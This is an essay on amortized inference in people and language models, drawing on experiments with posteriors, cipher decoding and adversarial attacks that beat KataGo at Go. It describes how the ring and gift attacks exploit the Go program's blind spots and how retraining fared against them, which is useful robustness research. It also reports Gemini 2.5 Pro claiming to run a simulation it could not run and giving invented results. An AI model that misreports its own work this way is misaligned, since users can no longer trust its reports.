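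Dasgupta's account of the taxi-cab problem is less convincing. In this problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says a cab in an accident was green. The probability that it was green is 41%, but someone who ignores the base rate would answer 80%. Other researchers found that people use the base rate more when each person sees the problem with two different base rates. Dasgupta explains that each person sees only one base rate in the usual design, so a recognition model would not learn to use it.

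However, a network trained only on cases with 15% green cabs should build that figure into all its answers and get this case about right. It would go wrong only if the base rate later changed. The theory therefore seems to require that people bring a recognition model from everyday life, where they met too few cases with different base rates. Dasgupta notes that treating the experiment as people's only experience is an extreme assumption.

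The account of belief bias, the tendency to reason better about believable information, depends on this broader experience. In one study of medical and other realistic problems, people's answers were close to Bayes' rule when the probabilities resembled real ones and much less so when they didn't, although the arithmetic was the same. If the recognition model learned from real cases, it had little training on unrealistic probabilities and should make larger errors on them.

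The same theory predicts memory effects, because one set of parameters serves all questions and learning from one question changes the answers to others. This requires people to keep learning between questions. In the photograph experiments, the recognition model would have to change noticeably within the few seconds between a question and its follow-up.

### Rival explanations

Several simpler explanations can account for some of these results. The table shows what each one predicts in its basic form.

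| Explanation | First question affects a related follow-up | First question affects an unrelated follow-up | Earlier questions determine which error people make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused or learned inference | Yes | Little or not at all | Yes |
| A short mental search with no memory | No | No | No |
| Anchoring on the previous number | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fixed distortion when reporting beliefs | No | No | No |
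| A single fixed heuristic | No | No | No |

Anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a number already in mind, predicts carry-over to any follow-up question. Carry-over was weaker between questions without a shared letter, which counts against anchoring as a full explanation. Some carry-over remained, though, so anchoring may have contributed. Anchoring also can't easily explain why mentioning a chair raises the estimate for all objects beginning with C, since a chair alone is less probable than the whole group.

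Dasgupta attributes the effect of wording on a single answer to a short mental search. She estimates that people consider about 230 possibilities for a question about a photograph, and about 110 if they are remembering digits at the same time. Her theory of reuse adds memory to this search. Reuse seems to save effort, because people who had to remember digits during the follow-up question remembered them better if the questions shared a letter. This counts against the alternative explanation that the follow-up search simply starts where the first one ended, which would carry over the bias without saving effort.

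The search explanation also fits the urn experiments poorly. With only two urns to consider, exact inference should be easy, but people still make mistakes.

People might instead reason correctly but avoid reporting extreme probabilities. This distortion would depend only on the correct answer, so it can't explain why two groups weighted the same test questions differently. In a more flexible theory by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, examples recalled for one question also contaminate the answer to the next. This predicts carry-over without deliberate reuse. Dasgupta regards the theory as complementary to amortization, and the two are hard to distinguish using only people's answers.

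People may also want to be consistent with their earlier answers. In perception experiments, people first decided whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right of a reference line, and that decision influenced their later estimates of its direction. Someone who has just said that objects beginning with C are unlikely may likewise treat that answer as a fact. Doing so is very close to reusing a stored summary, but a desire for consistency doesn't by itself predict faster answers or better memory for digits.

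Kahneman and Tversky explained base rate neglect with the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how well a described person matches their idea of an engineer and ignore how many engineers there are. This heuristic alone can't explain why people in other experiments underreact to the evidence. People might have several heuristics and choose between them, but Dasgupta objects that most theories of this choice require feedback about which heuristic worked, and people readily answer questions for which no feedback exists. A recognition model can learn without feedback, as the encoder of a variational autoencoder does.

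The urn experiment doesn't completely settle this dispute. After 80 trials in which the wheel nearly determined the answer, people may have learned to look at the wheel and only glance at the urns. That would be a habit of attention, not a learned approximation to the posterior. A test with the same probabilities but new displays might help, since a habit of looking at the wheel wouldn't transfer to a display without one.

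### Evidence from other experiments

Experts also don't seem to follow one fixed rule. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* studied radiologists' use of computer systems that help detect disease. The researchers predicted the radiologists' probability estimates less accurately without the base rate, so base rate neglect didn't fully explain the errors. Confusing the probability of a disease given a positive result with the probability of a positive result given the disease didn't fully explain them either. This is evidence against simple heuristics, but it doesn't test whether the radiologists were amortizing.

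An order effect within one problem isn't evidence of amortization, because a person who reuses no inference from other questions can still show one. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, point out that underweighting the prior makes beliefs depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a person starts with even odds and multiplies the current log-odds by 0.8 before adding each new piece of evidence. Two pieces of evidence worth +1 followed by one worth −1 give a final log-odds of 0.44, or a probability of 61%. If the −1 comes first, the result is 1.16, or 76%. Bayes' rule gives 73% in either order. The officer and photograph experiments avoid this confound because they look for effects between separate questions.

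It is also unclear whether one mechanism should explain so many errors. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* compares overly cautious answers with two other errors in causal reasoning. One is treating independent events as related, and the other is failing to lower the probability of one cause after learning that another was present. The cautious answers seemed to have a separate source, based on how they depended on time and how they related to people's confidence. This is a problem for theories that explain all three errors partly with the same mechanism. The recognition model wasn't among the theories criticized there, but it also explains many errors with one mechanism, so similar experiments could test it.

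Gershman is an author of all three main studies, and each study's new experiments used online volunteers paid small amounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. The later *Meta-learned models of cognition*, by Marcel Binz, Dasgupta, Schulz and others, proposes a broader research programme that models people with systems that learn how to learn. Researchers can train these systems on different sets of tasks to study which past experience would produce the errors that people make.

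## Whether language models' answers are amortized Bayesian beliefs

Psychologists can study people's beliefs only through what people say and do. Researchers can also look inside a language model, so they first have to decide what to count as its belief. There are three main candidates:

- The next-word probabilities. In a single pass, a language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.
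- A state read from the activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute along the way. Researchers fit a simple formula that converts these numbers into probabilities.
- The answer that the model gives after writing out its reasoning, which can take thousands of passes.

A language model can give different probabilities for the same question depending on how we measure them. Suppose we give a model all the percentages for the grinding pump and ask whether the bearing is worn, yes or no. The model might put 95% of its next-word probability on "yes", while a formula fitted to its activations might return 75%. After writing out Bayes' rule, the model might answer 64%, the exact posterior. The 95% may still be correct as a forecast of the next word. Someone who is 64% sure and may say only one word should say "yes", so an ideal forecaster of such answers would expect "yes" nearly every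 time.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured a difference of this kind in Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from 2026. Their prompt described four invented proteins, gave the average and spread of three properties for each, and reported a measurement of one of those properties. All four proteins were equally likely beforehand. The exact posterior for the most likely protein was 96.7%. When the model had to write down its probabilities immediately, it gave that protein 64.3%, and its answer was 0.32 nats from the posterior. When it reasoned in writing first, it gave 96.7%. The researchers didn't examine the model's activations.

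### Why training could produce Bayesian answers

Language models first train to predict the next word with log loss. The posterior predictive distribution minimizes the expected loss by averaging over the hidden causes of a text, such as its author, topic and purpose. A model that predicts the next word well in one pass therefore approximates this average, which is amortized inference.

This argument describes an ideal predictor and covers only the first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune models to follow instructions and solve problems, using objectives that don't lead to the posterior predictive. The posterior is also about text, so if most people who write about a question get it wrong, the ideal forecast of the next word is the wrong answer.

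*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The paper assumes that each training document has a hidden concept that doesn't change within the document, so predicting the text well requires inferring that concept. The examples in a prompt then act as evidence about the concept they share.

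Suppose a prompt lists "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", followed by "Brazil:". Paris and Tokyo are each their country's capital and largest city, so the examples fit both concepts equally well. If lists of capitals are four times as common in the training text as lists of largest cities, the posterior is 80% capitals and 20% largest cities, and the best forecast is 80% Brasília and 20% São Paulo. Adding "Australia: Canberra" rules out the largest-city concept and raises the forecast for Brasília to nearly 100%.

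Xie and colleagues tested this on a small synthetic dataset built from such concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network) learned in context. But the order of the examples affected the results, which wouldn't happen with exact inference from independent examples. Some models also did worse with examples than without any. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models and to interventions that change a model's output by altering its activations.

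### Small transformers with known posteriors

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for ordinary text, so in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers, most with about 2.7 million parameters, on synthetic tasks whose exact posteriors they could compute.

In one task, a secret code matches each of 20 inputs to a different output. The network receives matched pairs one at a time and predicts the output for a new input. The exact posterior is spread evenly over the outputs that haven't appeared yet, so after 16 pairs each of the four remaining outputs has a probability of 25%. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, far too many to memorize. The network's predictions for new inputs were on average 0.0008 nats from the posterior.

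Another task used hidden Markov models with five states. Each sequence came from a new random model. The input began with that model's probabilities, and the network had to update its prediction after every observation. The researchers compared the entropy of the network's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, with the entropy of the exact prediction. The table gives the average difference in bits. The network was trained only on sequences of 20 observations.

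| Observations in the sequence | Transformer | Network of the same size without attention or recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | – |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.40 |

The error grows smoothly with length, without a jump at 20 observations, which Agarwal and colleagues take as strong evidence that the network learned a general update rule. But the error is nearly 400 times larger at 50 observations than at 20, so the rule is much less exact outside the training range. The result also depends on the training setup. A second transformer of about the same size, which they used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on the same task. On a regression task with continuous hidden quantities, the error was 0.034 nats.

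Other researchers have found similar results on statistical problems. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator in cases with only 2, 5 or 10 possible underlying distributions, where the exact answer is easy to compute. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often came close to the results of long sampling runs.

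All these networks, like prior-data fitted networks, were trained on examples from one known family of problems. They show that transformers can amortize inference very accurately. A language model trains on a mixture of many kinds of text, and each kind of problem gets only a small share of the model's capacity.

### Reading a belief from the activations

Two different beliefs can lead to the same next-word probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and an observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle.

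- After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer can be certain that the random digit comes next.
- After seeing 1 and then 0, there are two equally likely possibilities. If the 0 was the random digit, another 0 comes next. If it was the fixed 0, a 1 comes next.

The forecast for the next digit is 50/50 in both cases. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. An observer who kept only the next-digit forecast could not tell the two cases apart.

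Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on data from a process with three hidden states, then used linear regression to predict the exact posterior over the states from 64 activation values. The exact posteriors form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered it. When they shuffled the posteriors across inputs, the regression no longer recovered the fractal.

They also used a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which share the same next-token forecast. The distances between beliefs in the activations matched the distances between the exact posteriors closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). They found this structure only by combining the activations of all the layers, because the final layer had lost it. Someone who studied only the network's output would have missed most of what it had inferred. However, the regression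 shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use all of it.

For a large language model, there is no exact posterior to fit a regression to, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders instead. These small networks rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning. The encoder chooses the features in one pass instead of searching for the best combination for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines this as amortized sparse inference, although the encoder outputs a list of feature strengths, not a posterior.

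A sparse autoencoder's standard encoder applies one linear formula per feature and sets low results to zero. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this encoder must have an amortization gap when there are more features than numbers in the activation and two or more features can be active at once.

For example, suppose a model has two activations, x and y, neither of them negative. Feature A raises x by 1, feature B raises y by 1, and feature C raises both by 1. The code with the fewest active features uses C for whatever x and y have in common, so the strength of C should be the smaller of x and y. A formula that returns y is right when x is 3 and y is 1, but when x is 1 and y is 3, it returns 3 instead of 1. No linear formula returns the smaller of two numbers in every case, but an encoder with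 one extra layer can.

O'Neill and colleagues found that more expressive encoders recovered the correct features more accurately on synthetic data, with little extra computation. These encoders also produced more interpretable features from the activations of GPT-2, a small language model. A strange belief found in a model's activations may therefore be an error introduced by the sparse autoencoder.

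### Testing whether beliefs are consistent

Researchers can also test for Bayesian inference without knowing the correct answer, using the martingale property. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian forecaster's current forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by how probable it considers each result. For example, a forecaster that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads can move to 60% after a head and 40% after a tail, because these average to 50%. If it moved to 60% after a head but only to 48% after a tail, the average would be 54%, which violates the property.

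Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a clinical trial with 100 patients to explain why the martingale property matters. A company has results for 50 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast for patient 100 can change depending on whether it first fills in results for patients 51 to 99.

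In one test, language models saw 50 simulated coin flips and generated more, and the results were compared with those of a Bayesian reference model. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of the reference, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when they generated 100. In a task with bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. These models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the reasoning still applies.

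A violation shows that a model isn't doing exact Bayesian inference, but the model could still be doing amortized inference, which is approximate. If a model has a 1% chance of a bad approximation at each flip, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues used short sequences for this reason. In their coin test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3, and they suggest instruction tuning as a possible cause. That explanation would fit the log-loss argument, which applies only to training on next-word prediction.

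Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that order effects should be counted as extra loss instead of as a refutation of the Bayesian account. By the log-loss result, a predictor's extra loss over a sequence measures how far it is from a Bayesian reference. In their experiments, transformers' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to one that copies the observed frequencies. After one coin flip lands heads, for example, copying the frequencies gives a 100% chance of another head, while Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives 67%. Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position.

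Consistency can also improve as a model produces more output. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Fine-tuning the model to avoid this drift made its forecasts more consistent without reducing accuracy, in effect amortizing the repeated answers into the weights. But a stable forecast can still be wrong, and levelling off doesn't prove that a model has the martingale property.

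Models' beliefs are much less consistent between conversations than within one. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site. Reaching a lower threshold can't be less probable than reaching a higher one, and two wordings of the same event should get the same probability. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations more than half the time. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, broke the rules in 10% of cases, and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. So the models seem to work out each answer from the wording of the prompt rather than retrieve it from one stored probability distribution.

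### Errors that follow the training text

Another objection comes from the kinds of mistakes that language models make. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) argued that training on next-word prediction affects how models perform even on tasks that look nothing like it. Models did better when the correct answer was probable text and when the task was common in the training data.

Decoding a simple cipher is a good test because the input determines the answer. If every letter has moved 12 places along the alphabet, only one message fits, and exact inference would find it however unusual it is. Now suppose a network decodes the letters only roughly. Its evidence favours the correct, unusual sentence over a more common one by 1,000 to 1, but the common sentence is 10,000 times as frequent in its training text. Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 1 for the wrong sentence.

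An amortized network with limited capacity would make these errors, so they are evidence against treating the answers as accurate beliefs, but not against amortized inference as such. The effect resembles the human underreaction to evidence in the urn experiments. A model that had only memorized common phrases would show a similar pattern, so these errors alone can't distinguish amortized inference from memorization.

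McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. When the message wasn't highly probable, it was also better at decoding a 13-place shift, which is common on the internet, than a 12-place shift, although both are decoded the same way.

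The model also wrote more reasoning for unusual cases. It used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, although its accuracy was almost the same (99.9% versus 100%). This fits the idea of refinement, since a worse starting point takes more computation to correct.

### What written reasoning changes

The gradient refinement described earlier uses the generative model at each step, so it moves the answer towards that model's posterior. In written reasoning, each step comes from the same network that gave the quick answer, and nothing outside the network corrects it.

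Working in steps can still help, because each step is easier than the whole problem. A network that can't estimate a posterior in one pass may be very reliable at multiplying two numbers, a far more common task in its training text. The chance of an error then grows with the number of steps. If each of 40 steps has a 99.5% chance of being right, the whole calculation has an 82% chance, unless the model notices and fixes a mistake.

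Filbry and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated investigations, each involving eight invented proteins. The model chose experiments, received the results and updated its probabilities. Without reasoning, all five models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein than an ideal Bayesian investigator. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posteriors, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal investigator throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or happened when a model ran out of its reasoning budget. The models also kept rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens.

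They then made the problem harder, so that no formula gave the posterior and the answer required a simulation. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. The table shows its answers for one example with four proteins.

| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
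| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

With reasoning alone, the model correctly concluded that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it described doing so and reported invented results that were 1.07 nats from the reference. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. No later evidence could have made them possible again, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. In the same situation, Gemma-4-31B went straight to an approximation without inventing a simulation.

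When Gemini 2.5 Pro used code, its answer was within about 0.001 nats of the reference. The program it wrote drew a million samples for each protein, so the answer came from direct inference, using a method the model had learned in training. A language model's final answer therefore may not be an amortized belief, even if its first guess was.

These tests supplied all the probabilities the models needed, so they measured how well the models calculate. Most real questions don't come with a stated prior and likelihood, and written reasoning may reinforce the first guess instead of correcting it. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test that measures how well a model's starting belief predicts the change in its belief during reasoning. Suppose answers that start at 70% end at 80% on average, and answers that start at 30% end at 20%. The change is half the distance between the starting belief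 and 50%, so the score is 0.5. A Bayesian reasoner would score zero, because it can't expect its own reasoning to push it in a particular direction.

*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when later evidence goes against it. It found statistically significant confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to an earlier conclusion, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. In one condition, GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, recognized 95% of the time that new evidence weakened its conclusion, but answered correctly about the conclusion itself only 20% of the time. On problems with simpler updates, its bias almost disappeared.

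## Whether greater capability removes amortization errors

Newer language models make fewer of the mistakes described above. For example, o1-preview was much better than its predecessors at rare tasks, and Gemma-4-31B matched an ideal Bayesian investigator when it reasoned in writing. If this trend continues, amortization errors might eventually disappear, but the way amortized systems learn suggests that some will remain.

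### Two arguments about accuracy

The optimistic argument goes like this:

1. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. A company, a robot and a chess program all do better if they correctly predict the consequences of their actions.
2. Training and competition favour systems that achieve their goals.
3. More capable systems will therefore have more accurate beliefs.

The amortization argument starts from the computation that accuracy requires:

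1. Every accurate answer takes computation, so a system that faces many questions has to answer most of them with a quick learned function.
2. Training lowers that function's error averaged over the query distribution, the mix of questions it trains on.
3. Rare questions barely affect this average, and some errors hardly change the loss even on common questions. Training does little to correct either.
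4. Quick beliefs will therefore stay systematically wrong in some places, even as average accuracy rises.

Both conclusions can be true, because a system can become more accurate on average and still be badly wrong about some kinds of questions. The disagreement is about whether a capable system would find and correct the remaining errors before they matter.

### Errors that cost nothing in training

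Accurate beliefs help with a goal only if they affect a decision. An error that never makes a decision worse is therefore not worth correcting, as long as the system keeps using the belief for the same decisions.

Suppose a network estimates a 1% probability that a certain kind of pump has a worn bearing, when the correct probability is 5%. For the garden pump in the earlier example, replacing the bearing was worthwhile only above a probability of one third, so the owner would leave the pump alone at either figure. The error would cost nothing, and training that rewarded only good repair decisions would never correct it. In the chemical plant, replacement was worthwhile above 2%. A plant using the same network would leave the bearing in place and face expected damage of $50,000, which a $20,000 shutdown would have prevented. The error would cost the plant an average of $30,000 per pump.

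Log loss penalizes the error by about 0.04 nats for each such pump, even when no decision depends on it. But if only one pump in 10,000 is of this kind, the error adds about 0.000004 nats to the average loss.

### What larger networks can fix

Larger networks usually make smaller errors, including on rare cases. A toy calculation shows how errors on rare cases can shrink yet remain much larger than errors on common ones.

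Suppose a network divides a fixed amount of capacity between common questions and rare ones, which make up one question in 10,000. With c units of capacity, the error on a kind of question is 1/c nats. Training minimizes the average error

f₁/c₁ + f₂/c₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies of the two kinds and c₁ + c₂ is fixed. At the minimum, moving a little capacity from one kind to the other no longer helps, which means that f₁/c₁² = f₂/c₂². Capacity is therefore proportional to the square root of frequency. The common questions are about 10,000 times as frequent, so they get about 100 times as much capacity, and the error on the rare questions is about 100 times as large.

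With 101 units of capacity, the error is 0.01 nats on common questions and 1 nat on rare ones. Doubling the capacity halves both errors, but the error on rare questions is still 100 times larger. Reducing the rare-question error to 0.01 nats would take 100 times the original capacity.

Real networks don't divide their capacity this neatly. Much of what they learn from common questions also helps with rare ones, and where it does, a larger network can do far better on rare questions than this calculation suggests.

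### Knowing when to think longer

A capable system could also detect hard questions and use more computation on them, as in the stopping rule for refinement. However, it also has to learn a quick way to identify those questions.

Suppose a system answers a million questions and gets 10,000 wrong. A learned warning signal flags 9,000 of the errors, and extra computation corrects them. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the system has no warning about the remaining 1,000 errors because those questions looked easy.

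Comparing several copies of the system may not reveal an error, because copies that share the error agree with each other. This can happen with prior-data fitted networks. The system then has to learn about the error from outside, for example when someone checks an answer or a decision turns out badly.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Go is a good test of these arguments because the best programs are far stronger than people and their mistakes are easy to verify. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

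KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to choose which continuations to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and its network is trained to predict the moves the search prefers and the results of the games.

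In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said afterwards that he wasn't confident he could beat it consistently even with this advantage.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had already found a much easier way to win by training a program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. During training, the program could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own.

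The attacking program builds a small group of stones that looks lost and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of connected stones. The attacking program then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the moves that save the ring.

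The attacking program is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about a beginner's level over more than 2,300 games on a public server. People can also learn the attack. A Go expert on the team used it to beat a strong KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15 games, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### More search helps, but slowly

KataGo can search longer before each move by using more visits, each of which extends the look-ahead by about one position. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The table shows how often the attacking program beat KataGo.

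| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacking program's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows have only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97% is too large to be chance. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is a very long time for a modest improvement in protection against this attack.

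Wang and colleagues also took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

These positions came from an early version of the attack, trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and was harder for KataGo to recognize. In five positions from games this version had won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Even if computation became a thousand times faster, a search that long would take more than six minutes per move.

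### How far retraining helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attack soon stopped working, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program further against the corrected networks, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

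Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other defences. One defence was nine rounds of alternating training, each of which trained a new attack to beat KataGo and then trained KataGo to beat that attack. The table combines the two studies. Its figure for the December 2023 network with 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments.

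| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 network | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 network | Ring attack after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 network | Ring attack after further training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
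| December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |

The gift attack exploits a weakness in KataGo that is unrelated to rings of stones. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rules then forbid it to recapture a stone.

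The results partly support both sides. Retraining against a known attack took little computation and worked well, and new attacks became harder to find. But every version still lost often to some new attack. In the nine-round training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. So the hard part was finding the rare cases the network misjudged, and the optimistic argument depends on a capable system being able to do that.

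The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The resulting program reached roughly top human level with 32,768 visits. The original attack beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, but after further training the attack won 78% even at 65,536 visits.

This casts doubt on the improvement that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *ResTNet*. Mixing convolutional and transformer layers reduced the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 prepared openings. They didn't train a new attack against their network, so the improvement might not last against an attacker who adapts.

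Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against itself is a likely cause of KataGo's weakness, because a program that meets only an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may never explore the positions that expose this weakness. However, Wu and colleagues trained their networks on a million games between strong human amateurs, and the purely convolutional one was still very vulnerable. Both kinds of training probably include very few large rings. David Wu, KataGo's creator, also considers such groups normally very rare.

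The forum essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concept, with one or two faults that training can remove, or it might have so many separate errors that attackers can always find another. The later experiments gave results somewhere between the two. Nearly all the reliable attacks used rings, which suggests one missing concept. But KataGo learned to handle each variation without learning the general idea, even though people find all the variations about equally easy.

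The newest network in either study dates from May 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, work on particular blind spots continued through 2025, and according to the project's training page, a new large network started playing practice games in April 2026. It is uncertain how well these later networks would resist a newly trained attack.

### An error of the network or of the search

Go has no hidden state, so KataGo's network is an example of amortized optimization, not amortized inference. But the rules determine the correct result of every position, and an unlimited search would find it. The network's quick evaluation can therefore be wrong relative to direct computation, just as an encoder's output can.

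An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues isolates this error. It caused KataGo, playing without search, to pass its turn, which let the attacker end the game while ahead under the scoring rules. Just before passing, KataGo's network predicted that it would win by an average of 135 points, when it was one move from losing by 86. The attacker's own network, trained on such games, predicted their results almost perfectly, so they were not too hard for a neural network to learn. The attack no longer worked when KataGo searched with 32 or more visits.

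The ring attack is different because it still works against a long search. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* describes the newer attacks as a horizon problem, in which the attacker delays the collapse for so many moves that the network doesn't detect it. Wang and colleagues have evidence for part of this. The last chance to save the ring came on average 6.4 moves before the capture in games against KataGo with few visits, and 8.4 moves before it in games against KataGo with 10 million visits. If a search had to consider five plausible replies at every move, two extra moves would require 25 times as many visits.

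The two explanations are compatible, because KataGo's search depends on its network. The network estimates which continuations are worth exploring and evaluates the positions at the end of them. If it rates the ring as safe, the search gives few visits to the moves that would capture or save it. Written reasoning in language models has a similar limitation, because the same network that gives the quick answer also generates each step.

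I therefore think the error originates in the network and the search fails to correct it. Retraining supports this view, since new weights were enough to defeat the original attack with only 32 visits per move. But the training data may be partly responsible. If neither side in a practice game recognizes that a ring is vulnerable, neither attacks it, so the ring survives and the recorded result confirms the wrong judgment. A network could predict such results perfectly and still misjudge these positions.

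### Why competition didn't expose the error

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited its weaknesses before they did, even though Go programs constantly compete. The most likely reason is that other programs share those weaknesses. The ring attack, trained only on KataGo, won 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. Human players have since used ring attacks successfully against both programs, and against FineArt and Sai.

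KataGo's official ratings have the same limitation. They are based on about two million games between its own networks, so a weakness that none of those networks exploits doesn't affect them. The KataGo project warns that relying on these games may slightly inflate the ratings.

Competition rewards accuracy, as the optimistic argument assumes, but only in situations that competitors create. Once attackers began using ring positions against KataGo, its developers responded by training it on such positions, and online players helped by finding new ones.

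### When rare cases become common

Rare cases can become common when an opponent looks for errors, but also when a system's own choices lead to them.

Suppose a system chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, but overestimates one plan in 1,000 by enough to make it look better than the rest. If it considers 10 plans, it has a 1% chance of choosing an overestimated one. With 100 plans the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. An error that affects 0.1% of plans can therefore spoil most choices, and considering more plans makes this worse. Underestimated plans cause less trouble because the system passes over them. A capable system can protect itself by examining its top-ranked plan more closely, but only if the closer examination doesn't repeat the error.

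The world can also change. The table shows the errors, in nats, of the earlier toy network with 101 units of capacity if the rare questions come to make up one in ten questions.

| Network | Rare questions in use | Error on common questions | Error on rare questions | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Original | 1 in 10 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.109 |
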